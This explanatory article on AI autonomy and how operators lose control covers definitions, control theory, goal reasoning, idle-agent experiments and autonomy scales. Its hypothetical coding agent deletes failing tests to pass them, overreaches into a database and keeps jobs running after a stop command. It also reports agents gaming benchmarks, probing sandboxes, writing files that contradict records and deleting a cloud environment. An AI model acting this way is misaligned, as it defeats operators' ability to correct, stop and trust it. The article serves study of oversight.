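# Autonomy in AI systems and how operators lose control of them

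## What autonomy and loss of control mean

Autonomy in an AI system is the degree to which the system senses its surroundings, sets goals, judges results and adjusts its behaviour without a person directing it. Loss of control means that the people running such a system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Researchers, companies and governments do not all use these terms in the same way.

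Suppose a small software company has forty failing tests in its payments code (a test is a short program that checks whether another program behaves correctly). One evening an engineer gives a coding agent access to the code, asks it to have every test passing by morning, and goes home. The AI lab that trained the underlying model is the designer. The company is the operator because it runs the system and ought to be able to direct and stop it. The result the engineer asked for, all tests passing, is the goal. The software counts as an agent because it takes a series of actions towards that goal and uses what it observes after each one. It runs the tests, reads the error messages, picks a likely cause, edits a file and runs the tests again. This repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is the control loop. Around midnight the agent traces a dozen failures to an outdated library and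 starts replacing it, which nobody asked for. Replacing the library is a sub-goal, a goal the agent adopts because it serves another one.

### Three meanings of autonomy

A system can run unsupervised and still have almost no autonomy. A thermostat, for example, works unwatched for years. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the standing example of a system with no goals of its own, since a person picks the temperature range and the device keeps the room inside it. This is automation, which means carrying out a task without a person doing it, whether or not the machine chooses anything for itself.

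The midnight decision about the library shows a different kind of autonomy. The company said what it wanted but not how to do it, so the agent chose a sub-goal itself. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from choosing sub-goals, and so does much of the difficulty of predicting what it will do. This kind of autonomy has little to do with supervision, because the agent could have picked the same sub-goal while the engineer watched every edit.

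To choose its own final goal, the agent would have to drop the tests and pursue a goal nobody gave it, such as redesigning the company's website. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines autonomy in roughly this way. A system is autonomous only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. The coding agent doesn't meet this definition, however many nights it runs alone, as long as it sticks to the payments code and the tests. A good deal of what vendors sell as autonomous wouldn't meet it either.

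The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as software that makes its own plans and can "autonomously act towards achieving goals" with whatever tools it has. The coding agent easily meets this definition, because "autonomously" here covers working unsupervised and choosing the steps. The same software is therefore autonomous in the UN panel's usage but not in the standard's. When somebody calls a system "fully autonomous", readers need to know whether they mean that nobody watches it, that it plans its own steps, or that it can change its own purpose. Each of these is also a matter of degree, which is why engineers have drawn up scales of autonomy.

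The strict test is harder to apply than it looks. Chin and colleagues adopt the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which allows a system's objectives to be implicit, and they infer implicit goals from what a system does. If the coding agent deletes the failing tests, every remaining test passes. The log may not show whether the agent changed its goal or followed its original goal completely literally. The answer affects what the company should repair the next day, but it hardly affects whether somebody should step in that night.

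Philosophers use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean self-government. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and in Kant's ethics a will is autonomous when it obeys a law that it gives itself. On many later accounts, a person is autonomous if they act on values they would endorse on reflection. An addict may therefore lack autonomy even when nobody is supervising him. Autonomy in the engineering sense does not imply self-government, and judging whether a system is under control does not require it. For example, the company can find out whether it is able to stop its coding agent without knowing whether the agent has a will. Similarly, Chin and colleagues treat anything that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way as a goal-setter, including corporations, and see no need to establish first whether it is conscious.

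### What control requires

Chin and colleagues complain that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. In a July 2026 preprint, they define a person or organisation as being in control if it can set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably reach them, excluding goals that would come about without any action. Faster-than-light travel fails this definition because it is not attainable. Winning the lottery honestly is possible, but nobody can do it reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. The reliability required depends on the setting: an engineer may ask for equipment that works 95% of the time, but no such figure exists for making good art.

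They also write the idea as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning whatever someone deploys to reach the goal. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably achieve it. An operator is in control of *g* if it has access to a system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes, so control is defined separately for each goal. The software company may have firm control of "customers can pay us on Monday" and none of "all tests pass by tomorrow", even though the tests exist to support the payments.

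On this account control has four requirements, and the overnight job puts a strain on all of them.

The operator must be able to **set goals and change them**. If a customer reports at nine in the evening that nobody should touch the payments code before an audit, someone has to be able to withdraw the agent's goal or give it another. The operator can lose this ability even when the system doesn't resist. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI system for one goal, later wants a different one, and finds the system too expensive to replace.

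Control requires a **working control loop**, in which sensing, decision-making and intervention all function. In the example, the agent's loop around the code runs every few minutes, but the company's loop around the agent stopped at seven, when the only person who could monitor the agent went home. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem that Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, according to which a good regulator needs a model of the thing it regulates. Even an engineer who is awake and has the log open will decide badly if she has no idea how the agent handles outdated libraries.

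The operator also needs enough **variety of response**. Ashby's *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) calls this the law of requisite variety. Suppose *d* disturbances can occur, the regulator has *r* responses, and no two disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *d*/*r*. An operator who can only let the agent run or kill it has two responses. If ten different disturbances can occur overnight, at least five outcomes remain possible, and the company is in control only if it finds all of them acceptable.

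Timing is part of variety. A heater strong enough for any blizzard will still fail if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year, and a guard who passes a door every three minutes leaves an intruder most of that time to work on the lock. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do in operation (effective variety). A powerful heater that its owner has capped to save fuel has plenty of intrinsic variety but too little effective variety. The same is true of a company whose engineers all have the right to stop the agent but, out of habit, never would.

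Lastly, **sub-goals must align** with the goals they serve. In this vocabulary, two goals are aligned if pursuing one contributes to the other, misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant to each other if neither happens. A delivery driver's goal of learning the guitar in his free time is irrelevant to his employer's goals. But if he earns a bonus for every barcode he scans at the right address, he can scan them all and keep the parcels, which satisfies the employer's measure without achieving its goal. An agent that deletes failing tests does the same. In both cases, the company has lost control even though the subordinate's own loop works perfectly.

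Variety and alignment conflict because each rule that holds the agent to the company's wishes also removes an action it could have used on an unexpected problem. An operator that tightens permissions until nothing can go wrong may end up with an agent that cannot repair the tests.

The four requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues show with the space shuttle *Challenger*. A rubber seal failed on a cold morning in 1986. This can be described as a shortage of variety, because the seal could not cope with the temperature, or as misalignment, because NASA's goal of launching often conflicted with its goal of launching safely. Both descriptions are true, and they point to different repairs. The four headings therefore work better as questions to ask about a failure than as categories for sorting failures. The definition is also very broad. It implies that a person who misses a train has lost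 some control, which Chin and colleagues accept.

### Losing the system and losing what it was for

Most writing on AI loss of control concerns losing control *of the AI*, meaning that people can no longer constrain what it does. Chin and colleagues define the term broadly to also include losing things people care about, such as a reliable food supply or a working payment service. Either loss can happen without the other.

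A delivery company loses control of a truck when the driver skids off the road, but the parcels still arrive if the company sends a second truck. The *Titanic* sank with five flooded compartments and would probably have stayed afloat with four.

The reverse case, in which an operator keeps control of an AI system but loses control of the service it provides, is easier to overlook. The payments firm Klarna deployed a customer-service assistant that, by the company's figures, did the work of 700 agents, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna slowed its hiring, but service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Nothing in this account suggests that Klarna was ever unable to switch the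 assistant off. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when a court is overwhelmed by fake evidence that its opponents produced with chatbots.

In judging a particular deployment, the narrower question about the system comes first because it has a definite, testable answer. How much that answer matters depends on the wider question. For example, a company with a second way of taking payments can withstand a more serious failure than a company without one.

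### When control counts as lost

In a variation of this example, the on-call engineer notices at two in the morning that the agent has moved from the payments code to the customer database. She sends the stop command, but it has no effect because jobs the agent started earlier are still running on other machines. By six, staff have withdrawn the agent's credentials and all its work has stopped. Did the company lose control?

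*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so operators who lose this ability for four hours have lost control during that time.

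The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The company's case does not meet this definition because recovery took only four hours of staff time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call these scenarios hypothesised and distinguish them from cases in which present systems act against their users' intentions. In their analysis, such a scenario would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

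The 2025 edition of the same report, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* also quotes, instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". That phrase describes what people know, and the engineer may well have had no clear path at five past two. "Extremely costly or impossible" describes the situation itself, regardless of what anyone knows. It also covers losses that are extremely costly but possible to reverse, so even this strict definition does not require the loss to be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to catastrophes on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that the impossible cases would vary in severity and need not end in extinction.

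The UN panel's usage is looser. Its passage on agents attaches no recovery condition to loss of control, which puts it closer to the EU code than to the Safety Report. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people grant them greater agency. It judges that current oversight cannot deal with models that hide their capabilities or recognise when someone is testing them, and it reports a growing number of cases of agents violating their instructions. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the 40-member panel, whose findings the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July.

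*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared a larger set of published definitions and found no common one. Some concern control and others concern oversight, and they differ on whether the loss could be reversed. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". The term covers events as severe as human extinction but, as that work notes, it also technically includes a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails.

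A good argument for the strict reading is that catastrophes call for a different kind of response, and a different urgency, than lesser cases do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 definition for this reason, because it excludes those lesser cases. A government that planned for every misbehaving chatbot as if it were an irrecoverable system would plan badly for both.

An operator cannot apply the strict reading, which counts only unrecoverable losses of control, during an incident. Whether control is recoverable often becomes clear only after people have tried to recover it, and the engineer on duty has to act before she knows. A register of incidents kept on the strict terms would also leave out cases where control was lost for four hours and then regained, though operators could learn from them. The EU code's test of ability is better for judging a system in use. Under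 that test, control is lost when the operator can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system, and the loss can be more or less severe or permanent.

Operators can lose control of an AI system by accident or by design. In an accident, they lose control that they meant to keep. For example, Chin and colleagues report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rewrote a cloud environment in December 2025, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Control is lost by design when somebody builds a system so that nobody can recall it, for instance by running it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party can switch off.

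## Describing how a system senses, sets goals, judges results and adjusts

Operators who want to know whether they could lose control of a system first need a description of how it works. They can get most of that description by asking what the system senses, where its goals come from, how it judges success, and what it can change about itself.

Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, argues that a definition of autonomy should leave out how a system senses, sets goals, judges results and adjusts. He defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve every goal in the presence of every uncertainty without outside intervention. For a car, the uncertainties might include hills and headwinds. This definition works well for comparing two cruise controls, but it helps less when one of them goes wrong. Two cars can hold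 the same speed on the same hills although one follows a fixed rule and the other has retuned its rule since it left the factory, and a mechanic needs to know which kind of car needs repair.

### A thermostat and a homeostat

A thermostat is a simple example. It senses only the air temperature and checks its results by comparing that temperature with a range a person has chosen. It cannot change itself, so it follows the same rule for as long as it is in use.

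Whether a goal comes from inside or outside a system depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Antsaklis describes a steel mill in which regulators hold the rollers at set speeds. A higher control layer chooses those speeds based on the orders, the maintenance schedule and the machines available. Each regulator gets its goal from outside, but the mill as a whole sets some of its own goals. A thermostat that takes its range from a scheduling program raises the same problem, which can be solved only by stating which parts the description covers.

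W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety came up earlier, finished a regulator called the homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital in England. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. A magnet swings on top of each unit, and its movement alters the currents that push the other magnets. Each unit senses how far its own magnet has strayed from the centre. Ashby fixed the goal of keeping that deviation within limits.

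When somebody pushes one of the four magnets, they all swing about and settle near the centre under some wirings, but run off towards the edge under others. If a magnet stays out of bounds, a stepping switch in its unit moves to the next position and connects a different set of electrical values, which Ashby had chosen at random. If the magnets stray again under the new wiring, the switch steps again, and it stops only when they stay within limits. With 25 positions on each of four switches, the machine has 25⁴, or 390,625, wirings to try.

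People set the goals of both the homeostat and the thermostat, but only the homeostat can change its own wiring. After a night of disturbances, Ashby would still have known what the homeostat was regulating, but he would have had to inspect the switches to learn how it was doing so. The machine keeps no record of wirings that worked before, so it may have to search again when an old disturbance returns.

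### One cycle of a language-model agent

The payments company's coding agent is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, does this.

In the model call, the harness sends the model one long text containing the standing instructions, the engineer's request, a list of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model returns a few lines of reasoning and a request to run the twelve tests that deal with refunds. The harness runs them, which is the tool action. All twelve fail with the same message about a missing date function, and the harness adds that message to the text as an observation. Then it calls the model again with the longer text. Until now the plan was to repair the tests one by one. The model now returns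 a revised plan, which is to replace the outdated library that should have supplied the function, and requests a list of installed packages. This begins the next cycle. The cycles continue until the model returns a request to finish or the harness reaches a limit.

Because the harness carries out every action, an operator can place a check between the model's request and its execution. The model senses only the text it is given, so a warning in a file can't affect its decisions unless a tool call opens that file.

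In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) compared the files available to language models with the files the models opened. They ran ten models in simulated public offices containing budgets, staffing tables and procedures, using a harness that permitted seven actions and up to 50 turns. When they asked for a short summary of the files in the directory, 86% of runs produced something, but only half opened the working records. A description of what an agent senses therefore has to cover both what its tools can access and what it reads.

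### What an agent can change about itself

When the agent switched from repairing tests to replacing a library, only the working text changed. This is the record that the harness sends with each call. Changes to it can redirect an agent completely within a minute, and it disappears when the session ends.

An agent's stored memory lasts longer than its working text. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026) put thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours, each with a body that could walk, jump, carry and throw. Every hour the software cleared each agent's working text and reset the island, but it kept the agent's files of past events and general knowledge. One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not set down the island's rock. It later tried from a greater height, succeeded, and found that throwing the rock hard produced new building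 blocks.

Cloos and colleagues later set the agents tasks such as building a tall tower against the clock, and agents with thirty hours of notes in these files generally did better than new agents. Deleting the entry for a technique harmed performance on the task that required it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. An operator can therefore repair an agent by editing its notes, but anyone else who can write to those notes can change the agent too. The agents rarely deleted anything themselves. They also saved small programs for later use, so operators inspecting an agent have to check its scripts as well as its notes.

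The trained weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model continues a text. They are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The island agents ran on an unmodified coding assistant, so everything they learned was in their files. If a designer retrains a model on records of its past work, the change reaches every operator who receives the new version. The payments company can close a session or delete a bad note itself, but to undo a change in the weights it needs an earlier version of the model, which it may have to get from the designer.

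### Judging success by a proxy

The engineer wanted payments to work but asked for the tests to pass. The tests are a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal because it is easier to check. A thermostat also uses a proxy, the temperature where it hangs. If it hangs above a radiator, it will keep its own corner at 21 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. But it can only switch the heating on and off, so the only error is where the installer put it. An agent with access to a whole codebase can try thousands of different actions, and some of them make more tests pass without helping payments work.

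Searching harder makes this worse. An action's score is *P* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the action's real worth and *E* is the measurement error. An agent that picks the highest *P* favours actions that are worth a lot, but also actions whose worth the measure overstates. If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ²ᵥ and σ²ₑ, the expected worth of an action that scores *p* is *p* × σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ). With equal variances, an action that scores 10 has an expected worth of 5. Comparing more actions raises the winning score, which widens the expected gap between score and worth.

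That is the milder case, in which the errors happen by chance. Deleting the failing tests is worse because the agent changes the measure. Deletion also takes seconds, while fixing the code may take all night. The agent can choose deletion without malice if its search includes that option and the score doesn't penalise it.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, reports that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. It describes one remedy, a leaderboard that automatically analyses the logs of agents' actions as well as their final scores.

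Researchers can be misled by their own proxies too. Kozachek and Srivastava report a "production rate", the share of runs in which an agent creates something or sets itself a task. An empty file and an inaccurate report count the same. On open-ended instructions, the small model Apertus-8B scored highest, at 90%, but in 64% of its runs that wrote a file, the files contained only boilerplate. The researchers therefore also sorted runs by whether the files contained claims that agreed with the office's records. An operator can do something similar by keeping a second set of tests where the agent cannot read or edit them.

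### Where goals come from

An operator learns more about a system from the source of its goals than from any of the other answers. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) uses notation from the AI researcher Michael Cox, in which a function β takes the current state *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g′*, which may be the old one. For the thermostat and the homeostat, β(*s*, *g*) = *g* in every state, so their goals never change, even when the homeostat rewires itself. For other systems, an operator should find out who wrote β and what it can return.

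In the simplest case, a person sets the goal and the system cannot change it. Classical planning, a branch of AI, works this way. The planner receives an initial state, a goal state and a model of what each available action does, and it returns a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal state. It does not monitor whether the plan is working.

People at work often give vague instructions. Kozachek and Srivastava give the example that an office might ask its AI system to "have a look at the proposals." The person has set a rough goal, but the agent must decide most of what that goal involves.

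#### Sub-goals from planning

A planner adds goals of its own even when it is given a precise one. It can do this by working backwards. For example, the tests will pass if the date function exists, the function will exist if the new library is in place, and installing the library requires network access. Each condition that does not yet hold becomes a sub-goal. Whenever Soar, an AI architecture from the 1980s, reaches an impasse in solving a problem, it creates a sub-goal to get past it. In a later version for simulated military aircraft, engineers included a hierarchy of goals covering doctrine, missions and tactics.

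Someone can trace each sub-goal of this sort back to the engineer's request by asking what it is for, but that doesn't mean the engineer approved it. She asked for passing tests and never considered network access. Some sub-goals, such as staying switched on, serve nearly any goal, so planning can lead a system to resist being stopped.

#### New goals from surprises

Planning can break a goal into steps, but it cannot detect when the goal is no longer the right one. A ship's computer that is planning a cargo run, for example, will keep planning it as a storm approaches. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed goal-driven autonomy as a design for this problem and built an agent named ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) to test it in a navy training simulator.

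Along with its plan, the planner produces expectations, which describe what the agent should observe after each action. Suppose the plan predicts calm water two hours out, but the agent observes signs of a storm. Under goal-driven autonomy, the agent then takes four steps. It detects the discrepancy and generates an explanation, which is that a storm is approaching. It uses the explanation to formulate a new goal of getting the ship to shelter. It then manages its goals by comparing the new one with those already pending and passing the most important to the planner. The ship turns for shelter, and the cargo goal stays pending until the storm has gone.

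A ship controlled by ARTUE could seek shelter from a storm without being told to at the time, because someone had already given it a rule for storms. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) explain in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* that experts wrote the rules that match situations to goals and set each goal's importance. ARTUE could not respond to a new situation without a relevant rule.

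Powell and colleagues then built a version that learns the rules by asking an expert which goal to choose. In their tests, a program stood in for the expert. The system reached 90% of the best attainable performance after five training trials in a submarine hunt and after fifteen in a scenario with a storm, an iceberg and a sinking ship. But if nobody criticised its choices, a wrong assumption from early in training could persist and cause what they call catastrophic failure. So an agent that learns which goals to choose still needs supervision, but during training rather than during the voyage.

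According to Aha, goal reasoning is useful when the operator isn't always available to choose goals and the designer can't list the right goal for every possible situation. For example, an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks among fishing nets and unmapped currents. In such cases, the operator also has the least chance of correcting a bad choice.

*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) argues that none of this needs a separate mechanism. In its experiments, a simulated navy ship had one permanent goal, to keep costs low. Moving cost 1, a hit on the ship cost 10 and the loss of a cargo ship cost 80. The ship could not detect submarines more than one square away. Before each move, its planner generated thirty possible arrangements of submarines, calculated the consequences of every available action in each, and chose the action with the lowest average cost.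 Over 200 random maps, this method beat standing still, moving at random, fixed patrols and simple reactions to attack. The ship also began to patrol, although it had no rule for patrolling.

ARTUE performed worse without its goal-reasoning component, but McKenney and Ruml consider that weak evidence. They point out that removing a car's carburettor stops the car, even though fuel injection may be the better design. The objection is fair, but their own experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it used seven-by-seven maps, gave the ship unlimited time to make decisions, and did not include ARTUE for comparison.

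An observer cannot determine a system's goals from its behaviour. A ship that stops guarding one convoy and hurries to another may have adopted a new goal, or it may be pursuing the old one with new information. In ARTUE, an operator can look at the list of pending goals and delete one. A cost-minimising planner has no such list, so an operator who wants to change its behaviour has to change the costs and work out the effects.

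#### Goals that agents invent

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and co-authors, covers agents that start with no task and generate their own goals and learning signals. "Autotelic" joins the Greek words for "self" and "end". These agents learn by reinforcement, which means by trial, error and a numerical reward. Usually the designer defines the reward, but an autotelic agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, and uses a function to score its behaviour against that goal. The score serves as the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour and picks another goal. The survey excludes systems that train on many goals but receive them all from outside.

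An agent that chooses its own goals can build its own curriculum. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) describes such an agent moving from easier to harder goals until it has mastered every skill it can achieve. The paper recommends expressing the goals in language because words can be recombined. An agent that has learned "open the chest" and "carry the lamp" can set itself the goal "put the lamp in the chest", even if no person has thought of it.

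The designer still decides how the agent selects goals and what form a goal can take. But recombination quickly produces more possible goals than a person could review in advance, so an operator can get only a description of the selection method rather than a list of the goals the agent might pursue.

### Which of these systems is autonomous

In the mid-1990s several researchers tried to define what makes an agent autonomous, and their definitions differed widely. Cristiano Castelfranchi's "Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture" (1995) gives the strictest one. In his account, an autonomous agent has its own goals and adopts someone else's only when that serves one of them. Others cannot write a goal into it directly and can influence it only by changing what it believes. The coding agent does not meet this definition, because it takes up the engineer's request without having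 a goal of its own that the request serves. ARTUE does not meet it either, because experts write its goals into its rules.

"A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy" (Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, 1995) defines an agent as any object that serves a goal, even a goal that exists only in the user's mind, so a cup holding tea qualifies. An autonomous agent must also have motivations from which it generates goals. This requirement prevents an infinite regress in which every agent gets its goals from another. Autotelic agents are autonomous under this definition if a built-in drive to learn counts as a motivation.

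Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. A thermostat barely meets this definition, while a payroll program doesn't because printing payslips doesn't change what the program reads next.

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own experience, regardless of whose goals it pursues. Their example is the dung beetle, which seals its nest with a ball of dung. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and mimes sealing the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the beetle still has the ball, and the beetle's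 experience cannot correct it. On this view, the homeostat has more autonomy than the thermostat, and the island agents had more in their thirtieth hour than in their first.

Part of the dispute arises because Russell and Norvig are concerned with where behaviour comes from, while Castelfranchi is concerned with where goals come from. There is still disagreement about what makes a goal an agent's own. Sceptics can argue that none of the goals belongs to the machine, because every mechanism described here came from a designer. By that standard, people would have no goals of their own either, since human hunger and curiosity came from evolution. Yet few people conclude that a hungry person is pursuing evolution's goal.

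Operators can leave that question open, but they need to know whether anyone could have listed the goal beforehand and whether anyone can still replace it. Castelfranchi treats the fact that nobody can directly overwrite an agent's goals as a guarantee of its autonomy, whereas control, in Chin and colleagues' account, requires that an operator can set and change goals. An operator would have to persuade a system that fully met Castelfranchi's definition to change its goals.

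The companies that sell agents use much weaker definitions. Lassiter and Bent report that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. Neither definition requires the agent to have its own goal.

### What agents do without a task

If goals come from the operator, taking away the task should leave a language-model agent with nothing to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this by running six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. The harness worked like the coding agent's, except that each cycle's output became the next cycle's input, so finishing did not end the run. Agents could act only by storing notes and sending messages to a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations.

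The agent stayed active in all eighteen runs. In seven, it set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, proposed an algorithm that uses "negative pheromones" as warnings, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agent took up philosophy, mostly about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 pursued projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 pursued philosophy in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

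Szeider attributes these patterns to training data and does not claim that the agents are self-aware. He also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. This is mildly reassuring at best, because agents that can only take notes and send messages have little opportunity to do either.

The prompt and the operator's replies both steered the agents. The prompt told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and must proactively choose what to explore. When the operator answered that it was mortal, the reply led one Opus run to reflect on finitude. Szeider also set the models' randomness very low, at zero for GPT-5, which makes three runs from the same prompt more alike. Low randomness cannot fully explain the similarity, because Grok's runs differed at the same setting, but three runs per model is a small sample for calling a tendency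 stable.

In Kozachek and Srivastava's much larger experiment, which used simulated offices, agents were closer to idle. Some runs gave the agent one of three open prompts, such as "Do what you want." The agent opened the working records in about 97% of these runs, but it produced anything or chose a task in only 18.7%, and 80.3% ended at the limit without the agent having written a file. In about a third of these runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. Across all runs, including those with a set task, agents spent more than a quarter of their turns re-reading files.

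Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. It examined its own thinking when given a notebook, a person to write to and a prompt about exploration. In an office full of records, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed inclination that emerges whenever the model has no task, and they indicate that the setting supplied much of the goal.

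The environment also affected how often agents tested their limits. The same ten models probed the sandbox's boundaries in an average of 0.87 turns per run in an earlier, empty environment, compared with 0.34 in the offices. Most of the probing in the offices was reasoning about blocked software packages, and there were few escape attempts.

None of those ten models was a frontier model of 2026, and a later one behaved differently. When Kozachek and Srivastava replaced Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", the newer model worked on a pending decision or a gap in the records in 87% of runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted those records. The other nine models mostly left such decisions and gaps alone. An operator who sees an older model do nothing in a test shouldn't expect the same of its successor.

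The island agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, kept busy for most of their thirty hours. They built towers, drew constellations in blocks and went bowling with the rock. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and challenged itself to hop round the circle without touching the ground. Their setup also encouraged activity, since a file described them as curious and easily bored, and software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file to test its influence. Some agents did rest, answering repeated automatic prompts with just a full stop each time.

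What agents learn while idle is not always useful. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, then gave a separate, fixed agent tasks in the same worlds. Open-source models explored little, and poor exploration could make the second agent perform worse than no exploration. On the island, by contrast, experience generally helped. An operator should compare an agent's performance with and without the notes from its idle time before adding them to its memory.

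Developers are already building agents that choose their own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes one that accepts a user's prompts and feedback but also sets its own tasks, so that "it appears they are choosing their own goals", although its programming has fixed bounds. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session that began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. With no further instruction, the agent picked tasks from its built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement. Its policy allowed it to inspect, report, make tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine, but not to publish anything, spend money or make destructive changes.

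## Grading a system's autonomy and choosing its level

An operator deciding whether to approve a system often wants a grade of its autonomy as well as a description. Engineers and researchers have proposed many scales for this. The scales measure different things, so the same agent can rank near the top of one and in the middle of another.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' email. The agent may refund up to $50 on its own. It drafts larger refunds for the manager to approve, and every Monday it sends her a report on the past week.

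### What each scale grades

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in "Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators" (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a decision. In the version that later writers use, they run roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
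2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if she asks.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it chooses to.
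10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

As the level rises to 6, the person gradually loses influence over what the computer does. From level 7 to level 9, she is told less about what it has done, which also weakens her control because she can't reverse an action she doesn't know about.

Sheridan later revised this approach with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000). The paper points out that the ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, although a machine can also take over the work that comes before a choice. It therefore grades four functions separately, from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. An air-traffic system might collect and analyse radar data with almost no help but leave the controller to decide which aircraft should turn.

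Carmakers use six levels of driving automation from SAE International, the engineering standards body. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises them. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car has a single assisting function. At level 2 the car combines several functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. The levels grade both how much of the driving the car does and the range of conditions in which it can do it.

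Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents, with grades from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). They add three dimensions: the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, the generality of its skills, and its efficacy (its power to change its surroundings). Efficacy combines the size of the agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). If each is ranked from 1 to 3 in the order listed, the efficacy grade is the sum of the two ranks minus one. An agent that can only observe gets 0.

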